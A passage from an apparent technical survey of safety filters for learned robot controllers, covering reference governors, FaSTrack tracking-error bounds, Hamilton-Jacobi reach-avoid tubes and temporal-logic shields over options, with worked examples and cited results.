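In a simulated system with two outputs, the governor approved about 84% of the first requested change. It kept the outputs within their limits over twelve updates, although at one update it approved less than 4% of the requested change. Extending the record from four transitions to twelve reduced the disagreement between the models by about a third at the point that Nguyen compared. But more data would have done little to make the governor less cautious, because at the limit and time step that the paper examines most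 closely, model uncertainty added about 0.00015 to the predicted output, while the approximations used to calculate the tube added 0.040. Learning from data was also easy in this test because only one number in the model was unknown.

### Commands around obstacles

Moving the command along a straight line works badly when there is an obstacle on the line. In the 3×3 grid with the unsafe centre, a governor that moved its command from cell 4 towards cell 6 would stop at the edge of cell 5 and stay there, so the robot would be safe but would never reach cell 6.

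Castroviejo-Fernandez and Kolmanovsky (2026), in *Dynamically Feasible Planning and Control in Complex Environments*, divide the free space into convex regions, such as boxes, that touch but do not overlap. A separate admissible set for each box would keep the worker inside that box, with no safe way to cross into the next. They therefore add a bridging region for each pair of neighbours, defined by all the boundary constraints of both boxes except the wall they share. This region forms a corridor through the opening between them. A planner chooses a sequence of boxes and places two intermediate commands at each opening, one on each side. The governor moves to the next region only when the current state and the last command are an admissible pair there.

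This arrangement keeps the worker within the limits and brings the command to its final target in finite time, as long as the target lies strictly inside the limits and the method starts with a safe command. The proof assumes a linear system without disturbances. The method also loses some time, because the worker must enter the admissible set of every region on its route even if a faster safe path exists.

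Castroviejo-Fernandez and Kolmanovsky tested the method on a simulated quadcopter among 35 buildings, with the free space divided into 141 boxes. In 140 flights from different starting points, the quadcopter never hit a building and always came within a metre of the target in 105 seconds. It often flew at its speed limit of 1 metre per second, so the governor was not especially conservative. Each decision took about 2.5 milliseconds on a laptop, while RusTReach, on a smaller computer, took longer than that to approve a single second of flight. The governor's advantage depends on an engineer having designed the worker to have simple, known dynamics, unlike those of a neural network.

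### What changes with a learned worker

A manager in hierarchical reinforcement learning could use the same update rule, with subgoals as commands. But repeating the last command is a safe fallback only if the worker's response to it stays safe indefinitely, and nobody designed the worker to be stable. If its training episodes ended as soon as it reached the subgoal, it was not trained to stay there, and it might stop, circle the subgoal or drift away.

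Good performance does not guarantee that a worker is safe. *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares learned policies for a robot arm in a handover task. The policy with a stability certificate completed the task safely, while the one without a certificate moved unstably and caused collisions. The paper concludes that training can converge on its objective and still produce an unsafe policy. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) points to a general reason: a network learns from a finite number of samples, but stability has to hold at every point in the region where the worker operates.

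A second difficulty is that a neural network's response is rarely linear in the state and the command, so the finite list of linear inequalities is no longer available. A designer can still measure how the worker responds. Li (2026), in *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?*, gave a trained walking policy commands from across its permitted range and fitted a model to the results, including the stumbles and slips. The model explained at least 92% of the variation in how far the robot moved and about 90% of the variation in its posture. These figures are averages over short periods, while a governor needs a bound on the worst error over an unlimited period. A fall could be among the cases that the model predicts badly. Li's controller falls back on the uncorrected command when a correction seems unreliable, but no proof shows that this command is safe.

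Further training removes the fallback even if the worker was initially stable. Suppose the governor has just issued 0.833 to the worker at rest at 0, and a training update then increases the worker's overshoot from 20% to 30%, so that it would peak at 1.083. With a request of 0.9, the governor can choose only commands between 0.833 and 0.9, all of which break the limit. It would have to lower the command to 0.769, which no value of $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 can do.

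In *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control*, Oveissi and Goel (2026) study this problem for a controller that keeps re-estimating its model of the machine and retuning itself. Their governor searches a range of commands instead of the line between the last command and the request. If no command keeps the predicted outputs within the limits for the next 200 steps, it mainly tries to minimize the total predicted violation. The method enforced the limits in three simulated examples, the largest with 100 state variables, but Oveissi and Goel do not prove that it always will.

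A designer can avoid the problem by freezing the worker, or by installing an update only when the current state and command form an admissible pair under the new version. Both still require a worker with a known response. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) shows one way to get one. A network learns to imitate a conventional controller that is already proven safe and stable and can tolerate errors up to a certain size. If the network's imitation errors stay below that size along the path the system takes, the proof also applies to the network. With random disturbances, the guarantee becomes probabilistic. It applies only to the network whose errors meet the bound, so a worker that keeps training needs a new check after each update.

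## Planning with a margin for the worker's tracking error

A reference governor predicts how the worker will respond to one fixed command. In another design, the command moves continuously, and the manager needs only a limit on how far the worker can stray from it, called the tracking-error bound. The manager plans a path for an imaginary point, using a simple motion model that makes planning fast, and the worker steers the real robot after that point. If the robot always stays within a distance $e$ of the point, the manager can keep the robot safe by planning as if every obstacle extended $e$ farther in every direction.

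Suppose a round robot with a radius of 0.3 metres has a planned path through a gap 2.0 metres wide. Its centre may be off the path by up to the tracking error bound $e$ on either side, and its body extends another 0.3 metres, so the gap must be at least $2(0.3 + e)$ metres wide. If $e$ is 0.5 metres, the robot needs 1.6 metres, and the filter accepts the route. If $e$ is 0.8 metres, it needs 2.2 metres, and the filter rejects the route, even though the robot is only 0.6 metres wide.

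The margin protects the robot only if the bound is correct. Engineers often set the margin from experience or measurements, as *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) does when planning paths for a robot that balances on a ball. Such a margin can prevent many collisions, but a gust of wind or a sharp turn that was missing from the tests may push the robot beyond it.

### The bound as a game of pursuit

*FaSTrack* ("Fast and Safe Tracking"; Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calculates the bound instead. It treats the problem as a game in which the worker chases the planned point, while the point and the wind both act to increase the distance between them. A real manager has no reason to increase that distance, but assuming that it does gives a bound that holds for every path the manager might choose.

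Let $r$ be the robot's state relative to the point, including the robot's own speed and tilt, and let $\ell(r)$ measure the tracking error. The value of the game over a time $T$ is

$$V(r,T) = \sup_{p,\,d}\; \inf_{u}\; \max_{t \in [0,T]} \ell(r_t),$$

where $p$ is the strategy of the planned point, $d$ is that of the disturbance and $u$ is the worker's control. This is the largest error that occurs if all sides play as well as they can. If $V$ settles to a limit $V_\infty$ as $T$ grows, the lowest value of $V_\infty$ is the smallest error that the worker can guarantee forever. The relative states with that value form the set in which the worker can keep the robot.

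The robot stays in this set because the future remaining at any later moment is part of the original future, so the largest error still to come cannot increase. A governor's last command is safe to repeat for the same reason. If the manager's choices or the wind are less adverse than the worst case, the worker's job only becomes easier.

A robot on a straight track shows where the bound comes from. Suppose the planned point moves at a speed of up to $v$ and can reverse instantly, while the robot's acceleration is at most $a$. If the point keeps moving right at speed $v$, the robot must eventually match that speed or keep falling behind. When the point reverses, the robot needs a time of $2v/a$ to match its new velocity, and the robot's position relative to the point shifts by $2v^2/a$ in that time. The best the robot can do is follow at a distance of $v^2/a$. After a reversal it is then $v^2/a$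 on the other side of the point, which is again behind it.

The bound on the track is therefore $v^2/a$. With an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the bound is 0.5 metres for a point moving at 1 metre per second and about 0.8 metres at 1.26 metres per second. In the gap example, increasing the planned speed by about a quarter would turn an approval into a refusal.

Herbert and colleagues calculated the tracking error bound for a simulated quadcopter with ten state variables. The planned point could move at up to 0.5 metres per second in each direction, and the wind could add at most 0.1 metres per second. The bound was 0.81 metres in each direction, so a quadcopter with a radius of 0.3 metres would need a gap of 2.22 metres.

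An extended version of *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) also covers cases in which $V$ never settles because the worker cannot keep up with the point. The bound then grows by a known amount over time, and the guarantee lasts only for a limited period. The method also shrinks the goal region by the bound, so that the robot is inside the original region when the point reaches the smaller one.

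If the planned point can stop instantly and the obstacles are fixed, the manager can always safely leave the point where it is. The robot may drift around the point but cannot leave the margin. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, however, the planning model is a simple car that always moves at the same speed, so the manager needs another way to avoid planning into a dead end.

### Who has to do the steering

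FaSTrack's bound holds for the controller that solves the game, but not necessarily for a trained worker. The worker may use any controller while the robot is well inside the set, but it must switch to the game's controller at the boundary. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a car used a standard tracking controller while its error was small and the game's controller once the error exceeded 0.02. The error stayed below 0.05, within the calculated bound of 0.065.

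A learned policy could replace the standard controller and do most of the steering, but the calculated bound would not apply to it without the switch at the boundary. The filter on the manager's commands is therefore sound only because this switch acts as a second safeguard while the worker is moving.

### Slower commands for narrow gaps

A single bound has to cover the fastest motion the manager may plan, which makes it too cautious in tight spaces. *Parameterized Fast and Safe Tracking (FaSTrack) using DeepReach* (Jeong, Gong and colleagues, 2024) makes the bound depend on the planned speed. As the robot moves, the method measures the distance to the nearest obstacle and chooses the highest speed whose bound fits within half that distance. In the paper's examples, navigation was 40% faster than with existing methods that plan while the robot is moving.

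Slowing down does not shrink the margin immediately, because the smaller bound holds only for a robot that starts inside it. For example, the robot may be 0.7 metres from the planned point when the manager switches to a speed with a bound of 0.5 metres. In such cases, Jeong and colleagues move the planned point to a clear position close enough to the robot, then plan a new path from there.

### Training a worker together with its bound

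Li, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking*, avoid the need for a second controller by certifying the learned worker itself. They use a storage function $W(e)$ of the tracking error $e$, here a vector that can include speeds as well as distances. The function is zero when the error is zero, positive otherwise, and grows without limit as the error grows. It must satisfy

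$$W(e) \ge 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \dot W(e) < 0$$

for every movement of the planned point and every disturbance within the stated limits, where $\dot W$ is the rate at which $W$ changes under the worker's control.

An error that starts in the set $W(e) \le 1$ stays there, because leaving would require $W$ to rise through 1, where the condition forces it to fall. Unlike MFNLC's Lyapunov function, a storage function may rise inside the set, which allows for a target that keeps moving and wind that keeps disturbing the robot.

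One neural network represents the worker and another represents $W$. During training, Li and colleagues also look for the smallest ellipsoid that contains the set, and use it as the error bound. To give the worker a good start, they train it to imitate a conventional controller that plans a short way ahead. A solver then searches for an error, a planned movement and a disturbance that together break the conditions. If it finds such a combination, they add it to the training data and repeat the process.

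If the solver finds no counterexample, the conditions hold within the region it searched, up to its numerical precision. The region can be limited, because the proof that the error stays in the set needs $W$ to fall only at the boundary, but it must cover the whole set, including that boundary. The published procedure stops after a maximum number of rounds and returns its latest networks even if the solver is still finding counterexamples, so a designer has to check how training ended before treating the bound as certified.

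Li and colleagues tested the method in three simulations: a car with four state variables, a more detailed car model with six, and the ten-variable quadcopter from the first FaSTrack paper. The tracking error stayed within the bound in the car and quadcopter runs for which they plotted one. The quadcopter avoided collisions when the manager planned with enlarged obstacles. Imitating the conventional controller reduced the tracking error of the more detailed car model, and the search for counterexamples made violations of the conditions much rarer in a separate random sample.

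These results show that the approach can work with a learned worker, but not how conservative it is. The paper does not compare its quadcopter bound with the 0.81 metres that Herbert and colleagues obtained under the same limits on tilt, speed and wind. The proof assumes that the worker reacts continuously, whereas the simulations use discrete time steps, and the method has not yet run on a real robot.

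### Screening goals with a reach-avoid tube

A tracking-error bound tells the manager which paths are wide enough. To choose among goals, a manager can instead ask from which states each goal is safely attainable. The backward reach-avoid tube of a goal contains those states. For a goal set $G$, a forbidden set $F$ and a time limit $H$, it is

$$\{\, s : \forall d \;\, \exists u \;\, \exists \tau \le H:\;\; s_\tau \in G \;\text{ and }\; s_t \notin F \text{ for all } t \le \tau \,\}.$$

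Here $d$ is a strategy for the disturbance, which can depend on the control $u$ so far but not on its future values. From any state in the tube, some control brings the system to the goal in time without entering the forbidden set, whatever the disturbance does.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which also solves the FaSTrack game, calculates the tube backwards from the time limit. It finds the reach-avoid payoff from each state under the best control and the worst disturbance, and the tube contains the states where this payoff is zero or less. A filter approves a subgoal if the current state is inside that subgoal's tube.

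This is the safe-path test with disturbances added, and it has the same weakness. Membership proves that a safe controller exists, but this protects the robot only if the worker follows that controller or the calculation included the worker's deviations in the disturbance.

In *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026), the goal of each tube is a refuge, and the manager may plan only through places from which the robot can get back to one. If the battery runs low or a sensor fails, the robot abandons its task and follows the tube's controller to the refuge. The robot must be inside the tube when the emergency begins, so its ordinary controller has to keep it there until then.

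The tubes come from a neural network, which can be wrong, so each tube is tested by simulating the controller from random states inside it. For a single tube, 1,375 simulations without a failure would establish, with a one-in-a-million chance of error, that the controller fails from at most 1% of the states. This limits the failure rate across the tube but does not prove that the robot's current state is safe.

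Hu, Siu and Chen (2026), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework*, apply a related check inside the planner. They calculate the states from which a collision is unavoidable, and the planner discards these before building a path. They warn that using sets of such states only as a hard filter can leave a robot stuck or moving back and forth, because the filter may reject intermediate steps the robot needs to reach its goal.

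### One planner with two workers

Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, treat the worker's deviations as a disturbance. Their manager guides a four-legged robot through an obstacle course with poles, a slope, a low overhang and slippery ground. It uses the tube to choose the robot's speed, turning rate and gait, such as crawling under the overhang. The planning model has only four continuous variables: two position coordinates, heading and speed. It allows for an error of up to 0.5 metres per second in the robot's velocity, which has to cover both outside forces and the worker's failure to move exactly as commanded.

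The researchers paired this manager with two workers, a model-based controller and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Each completed ten trials on the real robot while people pushed it or tried to hold it back. The researchers also ran 100 simulations with a learned worker at each of three disturbance levels.

| Test | Worker | Reached the goal | Share of those runs without a collision |
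|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | Model-based | 100% | 100% |
| Real robot | Learned | 100% | 100% |
| Simulation, no added disturbance | Learned | 100% | 100% |
| Simulation, 0.2 m/s | Learned | 100% | 99% |
| Simulation, 0.4 m/s | Learned | 99% | 81% |

The two workers behaved quite differently on the real robot. In one pair of runs, the learned policy finished the course in 17.9 seconds and the model-based controller took 58.6 seconds. The same manager kept both safe, which is good evidence that a designer can swap workers without recalculating the tube, provided both stay within the assumed error. However, the samples are small, and ten successes in ten trials are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 26%.

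All the reported collisions happened in simulation. Borquez and colleagues attribute those at the highest level to the worker's own error, which could combine with the added 0.4 metres per second to exceed the assumed 0.5. About one in five of the runs that reached the goal included a collision, although they call the violations rare. The deepest overlap between the robot and an obstacle averaged 4.8 centimetres, less than the 10-centimetre spacing of the grid used to calculate the tube. A margin for grid error might therefore have prevented many of these collisions.

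The manager still did better than the alternatives. At the same disturbance level, three planners that looked 0.4 to 2.5 seconds ahead avoided collisions in 15% to 48% of the runs that reached the goal. The tube covered 90 seconds, enough for the whole course.

The 0.5 metres per second is an empirical estimate, so the guarantee depends on a measurement of the worker. The model also adds the error only to the robot's position, so a worker that turns or speeds up more slowly than commanded violates the model's assumptions, even if its position error seems small.

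### The cost of more state variables

Borquez and colleagues could not include the robot's legs in the calculation, because the standard method stores a value at every point of a grid over all the state variables. Their grid had 980,000 points for each gait and took about seven hours to compute on a laptop processor. Afterward, the robot could look up each decision in about a millisecond.

The size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. Chen and colleagues' car had five variables, and its grid required about 55 million points, 23 hours of computation and 2 gigabytes of memory. A sixth variable with 30 grid values would raise this to about a month and 60 gigabytes. According to Ganai and colleagues, engineers have used the grid method in practice on systems with at most six variables.

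The margin for the ten-variable quadcopter could be computed only because its model splits into three independent parts, one for each direction of motion. The largest part has four variables and took about 12 hours to compute. A grid over all ten variables at the same resolution would have needed about $4 \times 10^{17}$ points. The split works for a quadcopter that stays close to level, but few walking robots have parts that move so independently.

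Engineers can calculate a tracking-error bound once and use it on any map, because the calculation uses only the robot's state relative to the planned point. A reach-avoid tube depends on the goal and the obstacles, so a new obstacle requires a new calculation. For this reason, Muenprasitivej and Aksaray trained their network to predict the tube for a new map.

Neural networks can also replace the grid for systems with many variables, but usually with a weaker guarantee. In the 2024 comparison by Ganai and colleagues, learned methods handle up to 112 state variables, but those that allow for worst-case disturbances have results for at most ten. The method that handles 112 assumes no disturbance, so it does not allow for a worker that strays from its commands.

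## Temporal-logic shields over options

A reach-avoid tube forbids the same states for the whole trip, but some rules depend on what happened earlier. A robot may have to keep out of a laboratory until it has collected a badge. A filter for such a rule needs memory. Designers can write these rules precisely in linear temporal logic (LTL), and a technique called shield synthesis turns them into a filter. Researchers developed shield synthesis for agents that choose one action at a time, but with options, an event that matters to the rule can happen while the worker is acting and the manager is waiting.

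### Rules about sequences

An LTL formula is built from propositions, which are statements such as "the robot is in the server room" that are true or false at each moment. The propositions that are true in a state are its labels, so every run of the robot produces a sequence of labels. Besides "not", "and" and "or", LTL has operators for time:

- $\mathbf{X}\,p$: $p$ is true at the next moment;
- $\mathbf{G}\,p$: $p$ is true now and always;
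- $\mathbf{F}\,p$: $p$ is true now or at some later moment;
- $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$: $q$ becomes true at some moment, and $p$ is true at every moment before that.

Suppose a robot in an office building must never enter the server room and must not enter the lab until it has a badge. The two rules are

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{server} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg\text{lab}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{badge}.$$

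The second formula demands more than the designer probably intended, because it also requires the robot to get a badge eventually. A robot that stays in the lobby forever violates it without ever going near the lab. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard definition of a safety formula: every violation must have a "bad prefix", a finite opening sequence that no continuation can put right. The run in the lobby has no bad prefix, since the robot could still fetch a badge at any time. The designer can turn the rule into a safety formula by also accepting runs that never enter the lab:

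$$(\neg\text{lab}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{badge}) \;\lor\; \mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{lab}.$$

Every violation now has a bad prefix, which ends when the robot enters the lab without a badge.

A safety automaton tracks such a rule using a finite number of states, and it changes state according to the labels it receives at each moment. The server-room rule needs two states, "ok" and "failed". The badge rule needs three, "unbadged", "badged" and "failed". From "unbadged", the label *badge* leads to "badged", the label *lab* on its own leads to "failed", and anything else changes nothing. Both "badged" and "failed" are permanent. An automaton can also check a plan written by a language model, but a learned worker's labels depend on the route it takes.

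### From a rule to a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, construct a shield in five steps:

1. They translate the rule into a safety automaton.
2. They write an abstract model of the environment, which specifies the labels that may follow each action. The model can leave out everything that has no bearing on the rule, and it needs no probabilities, but it must allow every label sequence that the real environment can produce.
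3. They combine the two into a game, in which each state pairs an automaton state with a model state. The environment chooses labels, the agent chooses actions, and the agent loses if the automaton reaches "failed".
4. They find the winning states, from which the agent can avoid failure whatever the environment does.
5. In each winning state, the shield allows exactly those actions that are sure to lead to another winning state.

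The fourth step is the procedure for finding $K$, applied to actions instead of commands and with the automaton's memory added to the state.

The paper's main example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the controller must keep each new valve setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at the highest inflow could take it from 94 to 100. It also forbids closing the valve below 4 litres, because three seconds at the highest outflow could empty a tank that holds 3. Both limits follow from the rule and the model, so nobody had to specify them by hand.

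Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the agent starts in a winning state and the environment fits the model, the agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one allowed action. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

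The result can serve as a pre-shield, which lists the safe actions, or as a post-shield, which replaces an unsafe choice. For post-shields, Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank several actions so the shield can carry out the highest-ranked safe one. Both kinds must stay in place after training, since the agent may depend on them, as the lane-changing managers did. Learning under a shield is generally guaranteed to converge only if the agent observes the automaton's state as well as its surroundings. Otherwise, the same door would seem to be open on some visits and closed on others for no reason.

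### Early and recent experiments

In one of the original experiments, a robot on a 9×9 grid had to visit coloured regions in a set order. It was not allowed to hit a wall or to stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded robot never broke the rules and tended to learn faster. An unshielded robot with large penalties for unsafe moves did not reach the maximum reward. The abstract model described the grid exactly, so the result does not show how well a shield works with an imperfect model.

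Recent experiments show a similar pattern in environments with random events. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that adds shields to standard training programs. The software calculates the risk of each action, the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. In one test, a robot crossed slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping at each step. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the robot rarely fell in and soon earned a high reward. Without a shield, it learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training.

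The software builds the model of such a grid automatically, but a designer still has to write the model for other environments. The software also stores every state of the model separately, which limits it to small state spaces. Both this study and the original one shielded single actions, so neither tested a worker that acts for many steps after each choice.

### Labels missed between decisions

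Suppose the manager issues the option "go to the office", and the worker walks from the lobby through the server room to the office. If the automaton receives labels only when the manager makes a decision, it receives *lobby* and then *office*, so it stays in "ok" and does not detect the violation. The supervisor that received only the message that the robot had "arrived at 6" had the same problem.

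*The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li and colleagues, 2021) combines options with automata for tasks such as "deliver package a, then b, then c, return home and always avoid obstacles". In the basic version of the method, each forbidden label has a penalty, which the worker receives at every step where the label applies. A violation halfway through an option therefore makes that option less attractive but does not block it. If the robot can finish the task only by breaking a rule, the optimal policy breaks it, because the penalty for the violation is finite and the penalty for never finishing is infinite. Araki and colleagues point out that ending a training run at the first violation would put safety first instead, but would sometimes leave the task undone.

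A more general version handles rules that depend on past events. It predicts each option's final automaton state and passes the actual state on to the next option. But the published planning formula updates the automaton using only the labels of the option's final state. An implementation that followed the formula literally would still count the costs along the way, but it might plan the next option from the wrong automaton state. For example, if a robot picked up a badge on its way to the office, the planner would treat it as not having one.

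*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) avoids this mistake by updating the automaton after every step and ending the option as soon as a label changes the automaton state, so the manager's record is always correct. Under the server-room rule, though, the option ends only after the robot has entered the server room. Ending options early also returns control to the manager more often, and a safe option must be available each time.

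*Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022) uses LTL progression, which rewrites a formula after each observation to show what remains to be satisfied. The agent can then identify which propositions would make the formula false and avoid them on the way. Under the badge rule, *lab* is such a proposition until the robot has its badge. The method helps the worker choose a route, whereas a command filter has to predict the labels before the worker sets off.

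### Predicting what an option will do to the automaton

For a "never" rule, the order of the labels doesn't matter, so the filter needs only a list of the labels that may occur during the option. If *server* is on the list for "go to the office", the option can break the rule "never *server*".

Such a list is not enough to check the badge rule. Suppose the badges are at a security desk. One option takes the robot to the desk and then the lab, and another takes it to the lab and then the desk. Both have the list {*badge*, *lab*}, but only the first is safe for a robot without a badge. If the automaton received the whole list as a single observation, it would move to "badged" for both options, and the filter would approve the unsafe one. This is because the definition of "until" does not restrict $p$ at the moment when $q$ first becomes true, so a robot that enters the lab and receives its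 badge in the same step obeys the rule.

The filter has to work out which automaton states the option could lead to. Let $x$ be the place where the option $o$ starts and $q$ the automaton's state at that moment. Let $L(s)$ be the labels of state $s$, and let $\delta^*(q, \ell_1 \dots \ell_k)$ be the automaton's state after it has received the label sets $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_k$ one at a time. The lifted transition relation is

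$$\Delta(x,q,o) = \big\{\, \big(s_k,\; \delta^*(q,\, L(s_1)\dots L(s_k))\big) \;:\; s_1,\dots,s_k \text{ is a possible run of } o \text{ from } x \,\big\}.$$

Because "failed" is permanent, a run with a violation at any step still ends in "failed". An option that never ends would contribute nothing to this set, so the filter also adds "failed" to the set if any unfinished run can reach that state.

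The filter starts with the pair $(x,q)$ and adds every pair that the worker's next step could produce, repeating this from each new pair until no more appear. It then keeps the pairs in which the option may stop and any that have failed. There may be too many runs to list, but the number of pairs is at most the number of places times the number of automaton states.

Under the server-room rule, suppose the worker might go to the office by the corridor or through the server room. Starting from "ok", the relation contains both (office, ok) and (office, failed), so the filter blocks the option. If the filter read the labels only when the worker returned control to the manager, the relation would contain only (office, ok).

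For the badge rule, the result depends on the automaton's state when the option starts:

| Option from the lobby | Labels that may occur | Result if unbadged | Result if badged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk, then lab | *badge*, *lab* | badged | badged |
| Lab, then desk | *badge*, *lab* | failed | badged |
| Office, by the corridor or past the desk | *badge* | unbadged or badged | badged |

The second option is safe only if the robot has a badge, even though its starting place and route are the same either way. In the third case, the worker might or might not pick up a badge. If the robot records its labels at every step, the manager can determine afterwards whether it did. If the robot records only its location at hand-back, the manager has to allow for both possibilities, so the lab stays off limits even to a robot that has a badge.

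An option that causes no violation itself may still leave the robot in a state where every possible next option does. The filter therefore calculates the winning set $W$. This is the largest set of pairs $(x,q)$, none of them failed, in which at least one available option satisfies

$$\Delta(x,q,o) \subseteq W.$$

The shield allows exactly the options that meet this condition. $W$ is the set $K$ defined over pairs of robot state and automaton state, so the earlier proof applies. Suppose a goods lift carries anything that enters it straight into the lab. Entering the lift breaks no rule, but every continuation from (lift, unbadged) leads to "failed", so that pair is not in $W$. The pair (lift, badged) can be in $W$. The shield therefore keeps the robot out of the lift until it has a badge.

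### What the model must include

The proof holds only if the model covers every run that the worker can produce, including any label that applies only between two measurements. A worker that departs from the model can also disable the shield. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent wins the game if the environment does something that the model rules out. This is reasonable for the proof, which covers only environments that fit the model, but every later action then counts as winning, so the shield stops blocking anything. If the same construction were applied to options, one unexpected detour by the worker would disable the shield for the rest of the run. A designer can prevent this by making the robot stop and call for help when its labels do not fit the model.

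A model can also include behavior that the worker never produces. If the designer treats the corridor and the server room as one region, the west wing, with *server* as a possible label, the shield will block every option that crosses the west wing, even when the worker always uses the corridor. Dividing the region into two would solve this, but the model would be larger and the designer would need to know the worker's routes in more detail.

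Rare events cause the same caution. A shield that demands absolute safety blocks any option with a chance of failure, however small, and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a shield may block most actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a simulated delivery drone that the wind blew off course 5% of the time. A shield that allowed no risk made the drone fly around a building. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over the next 20 steps let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. With either of these shields, the drone learned faster and collected more reward than with the strict shield or with none.

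### Allowing a small risk

Limiting the risk of each choice does not limit the risk of the whole run, as with the robot that shuttled between cells 4 and 6. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the total probability of failure and leave unchanged every policy that respects that limit.

Suppose the limit on the probability of failure is 50%, and a coin toss decides whether a robot starts in the east or the west wing. Each wing has a harmless route and one that always ends in failure. A policy that takes the bad route in only one wing, whether east or west, fails half the time, which is within the limit. A shield that leaves all such policies unchanged has to allow the bad route in both wings, but then another policy can take it in both and fail every time. The shield observes only the robot's current wing, so it cannot distinguish these policies.

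Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this difficulty by making the agent commit in advance. The agent starts with a violation budget equal to the permitted probability of failure. With each action, it also assigns a budget to each possible next state, and the expected new budget must not exceed the current one. In the coin-toss example, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to the east wing and 0 to the west, since $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$. It may then take the bad route only in the east wing. Under some technical conditions, an agent following these rules can earn almost as much reward as the best safe policy.

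Their shield also works when the designer doesn't know the exact probabilities. It estimates a range for each one from sampled data and assumes the worst values in those ranges. The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, in two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and the game Pacman. Shields based on single best estimates often missed the required level of safety when there were few or moderately many samples. The robust shields, which used the ranges, met that level whenever they could be built, but with too few samples the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet it. More samples narrowed the ranges and raised the rewards.

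Sampling can't prove that something never happens. If 1,000 trials of the same choice all have the same outcome, the statistical method in the paper still allows a probability of up to about 0.37% for some other outcome, at 95% confidence. The designer must therefore either know which outcomes are possible or assume that every possible outcome has some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, the 1,000 trials rule out any other outcome at this confidence level.

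Collecting this much data is harder for options, because each trial of a complete option takes many steps. Ascari and colleagues learn the probability that each option will run safely instead of learning a complete model.

### When no option is allowed

Inside $W$, the manager always has at least one allowed option. The list of allowed options can be empty if the robot starts outside $W$, the worker does something the model excludes, or the rules change during the run. The software of Pranger and Könighofer then allows the actions with the lowest risk. This works when the model contains probabilities. In a model that treats the environment as an opponent, every choice from a losing state leads to failure in the worst case, so all choices have the same risk and the shield allows every one.

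$W$ may also be small because the manager has too few options. If the only option in the lobby is "go to the office" and the worker might cut through the server room, the lobby is a losing state, even though the robot could safely stay there. The designer can fix this by adding a "wait" option. Under the two building rules, any place where the robot can reliably stand still is then a winning state, unless the robot has already broken a rule. However, the robot may wait forever, which a safety shield does not prevent.

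Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, present a shield that also makes an agent pursue its goals. It identifies groups of actions that the agent must keep using to make progress and counts how often the agent has passed up the opportunity since it last used one. If the policy gives a helpful action the probability $\mu(a)$ and the count is $n$, the shield replaces this with

$$\mu(a) + \gamma n$$

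and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The parameter $\gamma$ determines how strongly the shield intervenes, and the user can change it while the agent is running.

Suppose the manager chooses "wait" with probability 0.9 and "go to the desk" with probability 0.1, and $\gamma$ is 0.1. After five missed opportunities, the weight of going to the desk is 0.6, which gives it a probability of $0.6/1.5$, or 40%. The shield also removes any action whose probability falls to a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, it removes "wait" after 80 missed opportunities, and the manager has to send the robot to the desk. A larger $\gamma$ would force the trip sooner but change the manager's choices more.

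The shield can also adapt if an action becomes unavailable or the user adds a rule. Anand and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated robot in a grid, where users could place walls and new goals while the robot was moving. The method needs to know which transitions are possible but not how probable they are. After a change, the shield's guarantee holds only if the robot is in a state that is winning under all the rules together. The guarantee fails, for example, if a new rule closes the lab while an option is taking the robot through it, because the robot is already breaking the rule.

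## Estimating the chance that a worker carries out a command safely

A shield over options needs a model that covers every run the worker might produce. Without such a model, or if the worker is bound to fail occasionally, a filter can use the probability test instead. It estimates how likely this worker is to carry out a command safely, and approves the command if that probability is high enough. Ascari and colleagues train a network to estimate this probability for every option in every state. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, run each worker many times to measure how often it succeeds, and combine the results into a figure for the whole task.

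### From safe steps to safe options

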